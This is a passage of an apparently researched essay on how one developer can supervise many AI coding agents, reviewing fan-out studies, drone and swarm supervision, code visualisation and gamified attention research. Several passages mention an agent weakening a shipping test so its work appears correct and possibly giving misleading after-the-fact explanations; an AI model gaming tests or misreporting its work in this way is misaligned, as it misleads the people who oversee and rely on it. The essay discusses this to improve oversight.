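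In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for targets. Eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots, which was more than anyone was likely to manage. The researchers measured how many robots were moving on average.

| Type of robot | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a sparser maze |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for its goal and stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
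| Bounces off obstacles and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a route around the obstacles near it | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The controls were the same throughout, so the differences came from the robots and the mazes. Olsen and Wood then made the interface worse by shrinking the display, which forced people to scroll. With the route-planning robots in the crowded maze, this reduced fan-out from 5.1 to 4.0, or by about a fifth. Swapping the smartest robots for the simplest reduced it by about 70%.

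Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time by leaving robots alone until they stopped. This overestimated how long people left them alone, because people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end or didn't trust it to get around an obstacle. They switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops or gets another, and divided that by interaction time. (The two versions of the formula agree if a robot keeps working while the person interacts with it.) The early interventions show that neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot, so a developer can raise her fan-out by trusting her agents more, even if they are no more reliable.

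### What faster switching can change

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, recovering the context, planning what the robot should do, and giving the command. AgentCraft's space bar mainly speeds up the first of these steps. Suppose finding the right session takes one of the developer's three minutes, recovering the context takes the other two, and the reply takes only seconds.

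| Change | Minutes the agent runs alone | Minutes of attention it needs | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding the session takes 0.2 minutes | 12 | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| Recovering context takes 1 minute | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Both of these | 12 | 1.2 | 11 |
| The agent runs twice as long | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| The agent runs for an hour and then needs a long review | 60 | 15 | 5 |

Cutting the search time to 0.2 minutes raises the number of agents she can direct from 5 to about 6.5. Even if she found every session instantly, she couldn't direct more than 7, because each visit would still include two minutes of catching up.

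Olsen and Goodrich suspect that recovering context is the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also warn that automatic selection can slow that recovery, because the person doesn't know why the software chose that robot. If pressing the space bar added 0.8 minutes of catching up, it would no longer have any benefit.

The software can also choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a security guard whose screen shows whichever camera picks up the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees a lot of waving trees. An agent that asks many trivial questions could monopolise the space bar in the same way.

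Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, since there are more of them to check and more situations to remember. Olsen and Wood found signs of this when they slowed down the bouncing robots. People could keep 4.4 of them moving instead of 1.6, but the estimated effort per interaction rose by about 40%. This fits Salomon's experience that cycling quickly between agents let him run more of them but soon tired him out.

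Delegating to an orchestrator changes neglect time instead. If the orchestrator answers routine questions, each agent might run for 24 minutes before it needs the developer, which would raise her fan-out to 9. But longer runs produce more work to review. In the last row of the table, the run and the review both take five times as long, so her fan-out is back to 5.

An orchestrator can still raise the total by managing several agents. Suppose the developer has five orchestrators, and each runs four agents for an hour before it needs 15 minutes of her time. She now has 20 agents at work instead of 5. Each hour of an agent's work got 15 minutes of her attention when she supervised the agents directly, and now it gets less than 4. That is fine if she used to spend the other 11 minutes answering questions that the orchestrator can answer just as well. But if she spent them catching mistakes, her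 fan-out has risen because her oversight has fallen, and the formula doesn't show the difference because it gives 20 agents in both cases.

### Agents that wait

The basic formula assumes that the person notices every request and responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting for attention:

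fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. If the developer's agents wait an average of one minute because she is busy and two because she hasn't noticed them, her fan-out falls from 5 to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3. Adding the waits to the time she spends on each agent is a rough approximation, since an agent that waits unnoticed takes up none of her time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

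Twelve people tested it, most of whom had flying experience or were in the armed forces or officer training. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew planned routes, but participants had to change the plans when something unexpected happened.

Participants took an average of 81.5 seconds to work out and send a solution once they turned to a drone with a problem. Drones in a queue waited 35.0 seconds on average. When nobody had noticed a problem, the average wait was 263.7 seconds. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

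The researchers counted a wait as unnoticed only if the participant wasn't doing anything else at the time, so these drones were losing time while somebody was free to help them. This is a good argument for a blinking card, a sound or a space-bar shortcut. In the developer's case, a shortcut that cut her search to 0.2 minutes and ended the unnoticed waits would raise her fan-out from 3 to about 4.8. This increase of nearly 60% is twice the gain that the basic formula gives for faster searching alone. A plain list with reliable alerts could produce the same increase.

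Alerts can also draw attention to the wrong place. One version of the software highlighted periods when several drones would need the participant at once and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users fixated on perfecting the schedule, missed other problems and ended up with longer queues. Another version fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. People had much less to do, but unnoticed problems still contributed to a 36% drop in predicted fan-out. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, people overlooked problems for surprisingly long with only four drones to watch.

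### One person and 100 robots

Claims about how many drones one person can supervise depend on what supervision includes. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports that one experienced operator could efficiently monitor the condition of up to 15 drones. The researchers needed a separate study to find out how many an operator could manage when the job also included the drones' missions and onboard equipment. A developer could likewise check that 15 agent sessions are running without knowing whether the code they produce is good.

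The largest numbers come from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams sent swarms of small ground robots and drones into mock towns to find and deal with targets. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes the final exercise in November 2021 and concludes that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

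The interface, built in the Unity game engine, would look familiar to a strategy-game player. It showed the commander a 3D model of the town in a virtual-reality headset. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task. Robots with the same task appeared as a group in the same colour. A panel on the commander's left listed the tasks in progress, and one on the right listed threats.

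The commander rarely controlled individual robots. The team prepared mission plans in advance, and the commander launched them one phase at a time. The commander could also add a new task, such as inspecting a building, and software would pick suitable robots nearby. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to that of a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments. In the formula, this arrangement raises neglect time, because each robot can carry on without the commander, and it spreads each interaction over a whole group.

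Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were above the threshold for overload. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual part of the workload from a model of someone supervising a single large drone. Watching is a big part of a swarm commander's job, so the real workload may have been higher.

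The figure of 100 also needs some explanation. On one day, a commander began with 91 real vehicles and, after the team added 30 simulated ones, sent out 103 different vehicles, though they weren't necessarily all active at once. The largest swarm, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and sometimes told the commander which task to issue next. Both commanders had helped build the system and had been on the project for four years.

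The commanders' workload depended less on the number of robots than on whether the system was working. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred while network problems were forcing the team to restart with 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the commander's estimated workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

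The other commander felt "red lined" when the automatic selection couldn't be trusted. In one session, the software would assign real and simulated drones to the same task. The commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, because launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. When position data arrived half a minute late, the same commander called it "flying blind".

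This is encouraging for AgentCraft's campaigns, in which a person approves a plan and an orchestrator manages the agents. It is less encouraging for cycling quickly between individual agents, which is closer to the work that overloaded the commander. It also suggests that someone who delegates to 100 agents needs a plan for when delegation stops working. It may be sensible to stop most of the agents then, because a person can't suddenly supervise 100 of them one by one.

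### Does skill at games carry over?

Strategy games require people to divide their attention. According to *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, a StarCraft 2 player has to gather resources, build an army, command it and find out what the opponent is doing, while moving the view around a large map. Because the game runs in real time, players have a strong incentive to give commands quickly.

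The best evidence that this trains anything more general comes from *Real-Time Strategy Game Training* by Glass, Maddox and Love (2013). They randomly assigned 72 women who played less than two hours of video games a week to 40 hours of either the original StarCraft or The Sims 2, a game about running a household. The women took nine laboratory tests before and after. Five measured cognitive flexibility, roughly the ability to switch between mental tasks and coordinate them. The other four measured abilities such as visual search and memory for digits.

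The StarCraft players improved more than the Sims players on the flexibility tests. The results were about 41 times as likely if StarCraft had a benefit as if it had none. On the other tests, the evidence strongly favored no benefit. Some StarCraft players had to run two bases in separate parts of the map, and they had a clearer advantage over the Sims players than those with one base did. But a direct comparison of the two StarCraft groups found no strong evidence of a difference.

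Glass and colleagues had also switched off the game's map alerts, so players had to remember what was happening out of view. AgentCraft's space bar shortcut removes that need. If remembering is what trains people, the shortcut may also remove some of the practice.

Nobody in this experiment supervised robots or agents, and the test of switching between two tasks showed only a small effect (0.18 standard deviations). Glass and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from single tests. They also cite an earlier experiment in which young adults did not improve on cognitive tests after playing a strategy game for 23.5 hours. A general benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it comes largely from one result.

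There is less evidence from practical work. *Supervised Classification of Operator Functional State Based on Physiological Data* describes an experiment in which 22 men with gaming experience controlled a simulated drone swarm. The researchers chose them as stand-ins for future drone operators because no expert operators existed yet. The researchers assumed gamers would be suitable and didn't compare them with anyone else. The OFFSET commanders also played video games for three to eight hours a week, but they spent as many hours using the swarm interface, which is a likelier source of their skill.

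A clear advantage in a game can disappear in a professional task. In *Influence of Regular Video Game Play on the Basic Skills*, a study of 50 people, regular gamers scored higher than non-gamers at the shooting game Splatoon but did no better overall on a simulator for keyhole joint surgery. Some earlier studies did find a link between gaming and performance in simulated surgery. Surgery depends on fine hand movements, so it is a poor guide to supervising software agents.

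Experienced strategy-game players will probably learn AgentCraft's controls faster and feel more at home on its map, which could strongly affect whether they keep using it. But they still need to know about programming and the shop to judge whether a change to the shop's pricing code is right.

### How agents differ from game units

A strategy game calculates every unit's position, health and orders, so the player can rely on what the screen shows. The information hidden from the player is mostly about the opponent. A person supervising agents has to worry about hidden information about her own agents, such as whether their work is any good.

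Olsen and Goodrich noticed a version of this problem with robots. A robot moving quickly towards its target can appear to be doing well even as it heads into a dead end. A person can at least see the dead end on a map, but in the free-shipping example, weakening the test improved every visible sign of progress.

Hidden errors also make fan-out look higher than it is. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task after 4 minutes but carries on until it reports back after 12. Its true neglect time is 4 minutes, because its performance became unacceptable then. With 3 minutes of attention per visit, the developer's fan-out would be about 2.3. If she used the times when her agents report back, she would calculate 5 and might never find out that she has too many agents.

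In OFFSET, the commander seldom had to judge whether a robot had misunderstood what it saw. The targets carried printed codes that the robots' cameras could read, and the software looked up each code to see whether it represented a hostile fighter, a medic or something else. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. Coding agents are much closer to that case, since their reports often need checking.

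Units in a game also have known abilities. Every archer of a given type can do the same things, but an agent may fix one bug perfectly and misread a similar one an hour later. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who don't understand what a robot can do will ignore its abilities and set it more cautious goals, which lowers fan-out. Overconfidence in a robot's abilities would raise fan-out, at least nominally.

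Developers also get slower feedback than players do. A player who sends too few soldiers sees them lose within seconds and can do better next time. A developer who accepts the weakened shipping test may hear about it weeks later from a customer who paid $4.99, and by then the developer has probably forgotten the session. Without quick feedback, she has little chance to learn which agents she can safely leave alone.

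Finally, players can lose units and still win. A commander in OFFSET could also lose dozens of robots and continue the mission with the rest. But agents working on one program all contribute to the same result, and a single bad edit can spoil it even if the other agents did well.

The comparison with games works better when failures do little harm and are easy to see. If ten agents each try to make a slow page load faster, the developer can time all ten versions and keep the fastest. She doesn't need to follow each agent closely, as long as she checks that the page still does everything it should in that version. If the agents were changing how the shop calculates prices, she would have to read all ten versions of the code.

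## When does a picture of the work beat a list?

A map of agents is worth having when position on it represents something the viewer needs to know. In a strategy game, position matters because it limits what a unit can do. An archer can hit only the enemies within range, and soldiers on the far side of the map arrive late. Position doesn't limit coding agents this way. An agent can edit a file in one corner of AgentCraft's map and, a second later, another file in the opposite corner, so the developer may learn nothing useful from the distance between two figures.

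Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002) put this more generally in *Animation*. Under their congruence principle, the structure of a picture should match the structure of the idea it conveys. People think of a route as a series of turns, for example, so a good route map makes the turns clear and can be vague about the length of each road. Under their apprehension principle, people must also be able to take in the picture easily and accurately, since a picture that matches its subject can still be too crowded or too fast to follow.

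Lists use position too. In a list sorted by waiting time, the top row is the agent that has waited longest. A map uses position to show which things are close together or belong to the same group, instead of how they rank. It should therefore work better than a list for questions about groups and worse for questions about rank or exact values. Experiments with programmers mostly support this.

### Software drawn as a city

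CodeCity draws a program as a 3D city. Each building is a class, a unit of code that combines data with the functions that work on it (its methods). Each district is a package, a group of classes. A taller building has more methods, a wider one holds more kinds of data, and a building's colour shows how many lines of code the class has.

Wettel, Lanza and Robbes, who made CodeCity, tested it on 41 people in *Software Systems as Cities* (2011). About half were professional programmers, and the rest were students and researchers. Each person answered questions about one of two real programs, which had about 93,000 and 454,000 lines of code. Twenty-two people used CodeCity after an hour of training. The other 19 used Eclipse, a standard program for writing code, and Excel sheets with the same measurements. Everyone had up to ten minutes per task.

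On the eight tasks that counted, CodeCity users scored an average of 5.97 out of 8, 24% higher than the others' average of 4.80. CodeCity users also took 12% less time (36.1 minutes instead of 41.0). The results varied a lot between tasks. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1 for some of them, including one that Wettel and colleagues left out of the totals.

| Task | Smaller program: city | Smaller program: Eclipse or Excel | Larger program: city | Larger program: Eclipse or Excel |
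|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how widely a term is spread through the code | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Estimate how much of the program a change would affect | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Work out how the tests are organised | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Find the three classes with the most methods | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Find the three classes with the longest methods on average (left out) | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |

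The city helped most with questions about how widely something was spread through the program. When people searched for a term in Eclipse, they got a list of classes from several packages, and some concluded that the term was all over the program. CodeCity users could see how small a part of the city those classes occupied. They also did much better at estimating the effects of a change, although some of that advantage may have come from easier search, because finding everything that uses a class is awkward in Eclipse.

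To find the classes with the most methods, Excel users only had to sort a column, while CodeCity users had to look for the tallest buildings. Excel users were slightly faster but made more mistakes with the larger program.

The test-organisation task shows how a picture can mislead. The larger program contains classes with "Test" in their names but no unit tests (tests of small pieces of code). Most CodeCity users went by the names and answered incorrectly. A developer who sees an agent at a building labelled test_shipping.py could assume that the agent is testing something when it is weakening the test.

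A spreadsheet is much better than a picture like CodeCity's for answering questions that its designer didn't expect. Only one CodeCity user managed the task that Wettel and colleagues left out of their results, which depended on the average length of a class's methods. The city shows how many methods and lines a class has, but getting it to show the average required knowledge of CodeCity's programming language. Wettel and colleagues thought this was unreasonable to expect, which is fair if the aim is to test the picture and not the software around it. But if the task had counted, the city's lead would have fallen from 24% to about 6% in accuracy and from 12% to about 3% in time.

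### Cities in virtual reality

A second experiment, which also left out the task that CodeCity users had failed, again found a gain in accuracy. In *On the use of virtual reality in software visualization*, Romano, Capece and colleagues (2019) gave 42 students the smaller of the two programs to study with Eclipse and a measurement add-on, a new version of the city on an ordinary screen, or the same city in a virtual-reality headset.

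| Group | People | Average score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 13 | 4.75 | 43.4 |
| City on a screen | 12 | 6.18 | 38.2 |
| City in a headset | 17 | 5.79 | 27.3 |

Both city groups were significantly more accurate than the Eclipse group. Only the headset group was significantly faster, which weakens the first experiment's evidence that a city on an ordinary screen saves time.

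The students' opinions of their tools did not match these results. Twelve of the 13 Eclipse users agreed that their tool let them finish the tasks quickly, although they were the slowest group. All the headset users thought their tool had made their answers more accurate. Eight of the 12 students who used the city on a screen thought the same, although that group had the highest average score. Each student had used only one tool, so they had nothing to compare it with.

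*CodeCity* (Moreno-Lumbreras, Minelli and colleagues, 2023) compared viewing software drawn as a city in a headset and on a screen, in two experiments with 24 and 26 people. Everyone could find the part of the city that held the tests. Headset users finished the tasks much faster, with comparable accuracy overall. However, most tasks involved finding the top three files on some measure, which a sorted table would have shown at once. No group had a table, so the experiments can't show whether either version of the city was better than a table.

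Some participants complained that buildings hid each other. In the first experiment, headset users were less accurate than screen users at naming the top three files in order. Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues then made the city smaller, moved it closer and changed the angle so that every building was visible. In the second experiment, headset users generally did better than screen users. The participants were different and the screen group had more training, so the new view may not be the reason. Still, designers of a 3D city have to choose an angle that keeps buildings from hiding each other, a problem that table rows don't have.

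Development of these cities continues. *SecCityVR* (2025), for example, presents one in which people can explore a program's security vulnerabilities together.

### Realism and movement

The cities in the experiments did not change, and participants had minutes to study them. Someone supervising agents also has to notice changes, often while busy with something else. Navy crews have a similar problem when they monitor ships and aircraft on a screen.

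In *Naive Realism*, Smallman and St. John (2005) summarise a series of studies they did for the US Navy. Users liked small, realistic 3D pictures of ships and aircraft and expected to perform better with them, but they were better at identifying flat military symbols. This is because many real aircraft look alike, while a designer can make every symbol distinct. In a perspective view, users may also be unable to tell whether an aircraft is descending or has turned. People judged distances badly in 3D views, especially towards the back of the scene. Tversky and colleagues also report that people like 3D charts, but that these make little difference to memory and can make estimates worse.

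The findings about change are more relevant to agents. Even people actively watching a busy display could miss so many changes that they did little better than chance. When Smallman and St. John gave them a table that automatically listed important changes, response times fell by as much as 80% and people no longer missed any changes. Instant replay was worse than no help because people missed new changes while replaying old ones, though many users and colleagues had expected it to help.

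Smallman and St. John designed the table themselves, and their short article gives few details of the experiments. The result still makes sense, because a developer who comes back from lunch to eight agents needs to know which files have changed and which agents have stopped. A replay of eight characters moving around an office would take longer to watch and would leave most of that out.

These results aren't an argument against cartoon characters. Smallman and St. John recommend simplified icons that keep a familiar look, and found that people performed well with such icons and liked them. A pixel-art clerk is already simplified, so their criticism applies less to it than to 3D worlds, where perspective distorts distances and viewers can miss changes.

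Game-style interfaces also rely on animation. Tversky and colleagues reviewed experiments that used animation to teach people about complex systems, such as machines, the circulation of the blood and computer programs, and found hardly any good evidence that it worked better than still pictures with the same information. When animation seemed to work better, the comparison was usually unfair. In one study, only the animated diagram of the heart showed the paths of the blood. In others, people could control the animation but not the still picture, or had to predict what would happen next, which helps learning by itself.

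They argue that animations are often too fast or complex to follow, and that people tend to think of events as separate steps anyway. An agent's trace already consists of separate steps. A still diagram that shows a read, an edit and a test run side by side lets the developer compare them and look back, while an animated settler walking from the library to the forge adds only movement between steps.

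Tversky and colleagues limit their conclusions to teaching and think animation is more promising for showing changes in real time or shifts in viewpoint. For example, when a user presses the space bar in AgentCraft to go to another agent, a smooth movement across the map might help them keep their bearings better than a sudden jump. An animated character can also show that something is happening, although a progress bar does this in less space.

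### From Minecraft to a flat canvas

The developer Norbert Kozsir tried 3D on his own work and then moved away from it. His *What happens if you put work into the second dimension?* (2026) describes putting agents into Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks in a shared world. Minecraft already had 3D graphics, controls and networking, so he could try out ideas without building those parts himself. He also liked the thought of working in a place he could share with other people.

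Kozsir didn't take the Minecraft version very far. After he joined the software company FlutterFlow, he built a 3D workspace that ran without the game. He worked in it for an afternoon and got dizzy from flying and looking around, and switching between tasks made the dizziness worse. One of the company's founders thought the idea would be more interesting in 2D. Kozsir made a 2D version the next day, and his colleagues soon preferred it to switching between tabs. It became a product called Campus.

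Campus is a large canvas on which users arrange working terminals, browsers and apps as tiles, so they can type to an agent without opening another window. Kozsir groups tiles by job. In the online shop, the receipt agent's terminal could sit beside the running checkout page and the customer's complaint. Olsen and Goodrich suspected that the slowest part of switching between agents was recovering the context, and grouping tiles this way should help with that.

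Kozsir says he can tell what each terminal is for by its position and size, even on a canvas that looks like a mess to other people. With tabs, he had to click around to find out. He says he measured nothing, and he works for the company that makes Campus. His account is still useful because he put effort into the 3D versions before giving them up.

He can presumably find his way around partly because he placed the tiles himself. In a file map, the software decides where everything goes, and it can move things after the user has learned where they are. Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues point out that in the original CodeCity layout, a new building could force all the others to move. They used a spiral layout that new files disrupt less. This stability matters a lot with agents, which may create dozens of files in a day.

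### Pictures that show what must be true

Control rooms provide a better argument for pictures. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, starts from the rules that govern a system and shows them on the screen.

Suppose 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 8 flow out. The tank should gain 2 litres a minute. If the level stays the same, there is a leak or a faulty sensor, but each of the three readings may look normal. An operator with a list of readings has to do the arithmetic to notice the problem. An ecological display could draw the expected level beside the actual one, so the operator would see a gap open between them. The designers don't need to have predicted that particular leak, because the difference between inflow and outflow should match the change in the tank whatever has gone wrong.

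In a 2008 study, Catherine Burns and colleagues tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, comparing them with traditional displays and a more modern design. The ecological displays improved operators' situation awareness in events that had no written procedure, mainly while operators were still detecting the problem, but had no consistent advantage otherwise. They therefore helped when operators had to work out for themselves what was going on, which is also when a developer most needs help with an agent.

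The shop has rules too. The lines on a receipt should add up to the total, so a display could show their sum, $10.74, beside the receipt's total, $10.75. It could also show the free-shipping policy beside what the code charges for shipping on a $50 order, and the developer could see the problem without reading the trace.

Somebody has to write down the rules for a shop, because physics doesn't provide them as it does for a water tank. An agent might also change a rule to make its own work look right, as it did with the test, so the display would have to take its rules from a place the agents can't edit. Setting this up is more work than drawing a city, but the rules only have to cover things that would be expensive to get wrong, such as prices and payments.

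### Which agent is blocked?

A list is best for this question. It should put blocked agents at the top, sorted by waiting time, and show what each one is asking. An alert should draw attention to the list, because the drone operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment overlooked problems for minutes at a time.

On a map, the user has to search for the blocked agent. A still figure may be waiting for an answer, thinking or finished, so the map needs labels or colours to tell these states apart. Pressing the space bar in AgentCraft avoids this search by, in effect, taking the user through a hidden list of blocked agents.

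If a list keeps re-sorting itself, the user can't learn where each agent is. A designer could keep every session in a fixed place, as on Kozsir's canvas, and add a short queue for blocked sessions.

### Which two agents are touching the same files?

For an exact answer, a grid with a row for each file and a column for each agent works better than a map. With 20 agents there are 190 possible pairs of agents, but the developer only has to look for rows with more than one entry. In the shop, the grid might look like this.

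| File | Discount agent | Receipt agent | Login agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| pricing.py | Edited | Edited | |
| receipt.py | | Edited | |
| test_login.py | | | Edited |

A map is better than a list for judging how far an agent's work has spread, and CodeCity users answered this kind of question well. If the map marks changed files, the developer can see at a glance that the login agent has edited files in six districts when it should only be writing tests. With only a dozen files, a list grouped by folder would probably work just as well.

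Neither display shows that a change in one file has broken something in another. To see that, the developer needs a graph with lines between the files that depend on each other. If the bug-fixing agent changes a function, the graph can highlight the test that uses it, even if the two files are far apart on the map. Large programs have too many of these links to draw at once, so the graph should show only the files that agents have changed and their immediate neighbours.

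### Why did an agent choose its approach?

Showing why an agent made an edit calls for text, because a reason has no natural position on a map. The developer needs to see the edit beside the request, any reason the agent gave at the time, and the files it had just read. In the free-shipping example, she would see the agent read "$50 or more" in the policy and, 21 seconds later, change the test to $60.

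A diagram like VibeTrace's can help her find that moment in a long trace, but sometimes the trace won't contain a reason. The shop's agent gave none, and the model's hidden reasoning may be encrypted. She could ask the agent why it changed the test, but it would be writing the explanation after the fact and might leave out the real reason. She would do better to check the edit against the policy, which shows that the edit is wrong whatever the reason.

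## Do characters and play change how people watch and trust agents?

Game elements in a display might keep people watching for longer, and its characters might change what people believe about the agents. These effects could work against each other, because a developer who enjoys seeing agents as characters in a cheerful office may check the display more often but be less likely to question what it shows.

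Nobody seems to have tested whether a game-style display changes how people watch or trust agents. The closest study, Zhao and colleagues' quiz about a pixel-art office, used recorded runs and didn't measure trust or sustained attention. The evidence comes from other tasks, mostly attention tests and chatbot use, some of which only loosely resemble supervising agents.

### Why people stop noticing

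People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and first demonstrated it in the 1940s with a task modelled on radar monitoring.

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) sort explanations for why people get worse at watching over time into two groups. Some researchers think watching uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest can restore. Others think people still have just as much of the resource but direct more of it to other things, such as daydreaming, because the task doesn't seem worth their full attention. If watching uses up the resource, a livelier display might improve people's performance overall but couldn't stop the decline. If their attention wanders because the task is dull, a more rewarding display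 might keep them watching.

Robison and colleagues tested how feedback, a basic ingredient of games, affects performance on a monitoring task. In their first experiment, 595 students saw characters flash up for 40 milliseconds each and had to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The task lasted nine minutes, with four short breaks. At each break, about half the students saw their accuracy for the block they had just finished, and the rest saw only that the block was over. Students without feedback became clearly worse at telling zeros from Ds, while those with feedback finished about as well as they had started, partly because they improved after seeing their first score.

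In a second experiment, with 99 students and twice the length, both groups got worse, but the feedback group declined less. A third, with 281 students at another university, found no effect of feedback. Those students did better at the task overall, and Robison and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples explain the result. Feedback can evidently help, but not reliably enough for a designer to depend on it.

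It would also be hard to give this kind of feedback to someone supervising agents. The researchers knew where every zero was, but nobody knows in advance which of an agent's edits are wrong, so a display can't show the developer how many bad ones she has missed.

Vigilance is only part of her job. The signal in these tests disappears in a fraction of a second, so people have to keep watching. A blocked agent stays blocked until somebody answers it, so an alert can notify her without her having to watch for it. A bad edit is more like the laboratory signal because it goes by in seconds, but watching for it helps only if the display makes it look different from a good one.

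*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, notes that the decline in vigilance doesn't always appear, and that tasks can make it worse by demanding too much or too little. Someone monitoring several agents could easily have both problems in one afternoon.

### Points, cowboys and fish

*The effects of gamelike features and test location on cognitive test performance* (Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways of making a dull test more like a game. Its 287 participants viewed 300 pictures in about 11 minutes and had to press a key quickly for most of them and hold back for a quarter. In the plain version, people pressed for green objects and held back for red ones. A second version added points for fast, accurate responses. In the third, participants played a sheriff who had to shoot the cowboys who appeared in a saloon doorway and spare the civilians.

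Participants rated the version with points more highly than the plain one, but they responded no faster and were no better at ignoring the pictures they should have left alone. Participants found the cowboy version less repetitive than the plain one but very frustrating. With the cowboy version, they also responded more slowly, and their error rate for those pictures was 28% higher.

Lumsden and colleagues think this was largely because the cowboys and civilians had similar colours and poses, while red and green are easy to tell apart. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about stories, but it does show what can happen when artwork makes a signal harder to read. They mention an earlier game that added its theme around the pictures without changing them, which apparently did no harm. By the same reasoning, a designer can safely draw trees around a clear "waiting" label, but if a settler's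 pose is the only sign that an agent is waiting, it could be hard to read, as the cowboys were.

*Influence of game features on attention in adults* (Gallen, Schachtner and colleagues, 2023) had 94 adults do a plain test and a fishing game with the same rules and equally simple signals. They pressed a key when a white square in the test, or a fishing lure in the game, appeared at the top of the screen, and held back when it appeared at the bottom. The game added music, water noises, a competition, and fish worth different numbers of points.

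When more than three quarters of the items were targets, average performance was the same in both versions. When only about a fifth were targets, people were slower and less accurate in the game. Gallen and colleagues suspect that the game's extra features distracted people, and that frequent rewards made up for this when targets were common. The condition with few targets is more like supervising agents, although it still had a target about every nine seconds. Someone watching an agent display can go much longer without needing to do anything, while the scenery keeps moving.

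Results also differed between people. Younger adults did relatively better with the game and older adults with the plain test, mainly in how consistent their response times were. When targets were frequent, people with more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or a stronger response to rewards, also did relatively better with the game. Hours spent playing video games made no clear difference. A team that adopts a game-style display should therefore probably let each person switch it off, and shouldn't assume that gamers will benefit most.

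Some game elements seem to sustain attention. Robison and Nguyen (2023) had people race two computer-controlled avatars in a simple reaction test. The racers responded faster than people doing the standard test and slowed down less over time, whether or not they earned points. Without the race, performance declined less among people who earned points than among those who didn't.

Stories and artwork have a weaker record. In *No impact of story context and avatar power on performance*, neither the story nor the player's avatar affected performance, and motivation still fell over time. One suggested reason is that players had no concrete goal, so the task didn't feel like a game. In *Effects of Gamification on Performance and Subjective Listening Effort*, people found a game version of a hearing test more mentally demanding than the ordinary one and no more enjoyable.

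The review *Gamification of Cognitive Assessment and Cognitive Training* describes an exception. A program for practising switching between tasks worked better, and people were more willing to use it, when it had a rich story and themed graphics. But the review also describes a memory trainer that worked best with the fewest game features.

Points and competition have better evidence behind them than characters and scenery, which most agent displays offer. In these tests, points and competition rewarded people for paying attention. When an agent display keeps a score, like the harvest in Age of Agents, that score may be unrelated to whether anyone has checked the agents' work.

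### Fake aircraft for bored supervisors

The experiment most like supervising agents comes from air traffic control, where software may one day guide the planes while people watch for mistakes. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij et al., 2025) tested whether fictional aircraft could keep these supervisors alert. Sixteen students and staff from a Dutch university watched simulated automated traffic for 67 minutes and had to report seven scripted faults, such as two planes coming too close or one leaving by the wrong exit. Half also had to steer fictional aircraft, usually about two at a time, safely through the automated traffic. The automation then failed, and everyone directed its planes by hand for 12 minutes.

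The group with fictional aircraft reported less boredom and more concentration. But everyone in both groups caught all seven faults, so the experiment couldn't show whether the game improved detection. The game also didn't significantly improve participants' control of the planes after the failure.

Five of the eight people with fictional aircraft reported faults that weren't there, compared with one of the other eight. Badea and colleagues suggest that the people with fictional aircraft were more engaged and noticed borderline cases. They might also have been dividing their attention and judging less carefully. Some did find the fictional aircraft distracting, and the group rated the information on the screen less useful for understanding the traffic.

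Even the reduction in boredom may not carry over to a pixel-art office. The fictional aircraft let people practice the job they might have to take over, but someone watching a clerk type at a desk has nothing to do.

Badea and colleagues borrowed the idea from airport security, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and then notifies the screener that they were fake. They cite evidence that this improves detection. Agent displays lack this kind of feedback, but software could provide it by planting a weakened test in a copy of the online shop's code and then showing the developer whether she had caught it. The planted faults would have to be kept out of the real shop, and too many might lead her to take real faults less seriously, a risk that Badea and colleagues also raise for fake threats.

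### What a human-like agent makes people believe

Human-like features can increase trust in machines. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted an autonomous vehicle more when it had such features. It also cites a study in which how human a robot seemed was one of the strongest predictors of whether people trusted it and did what it asked.

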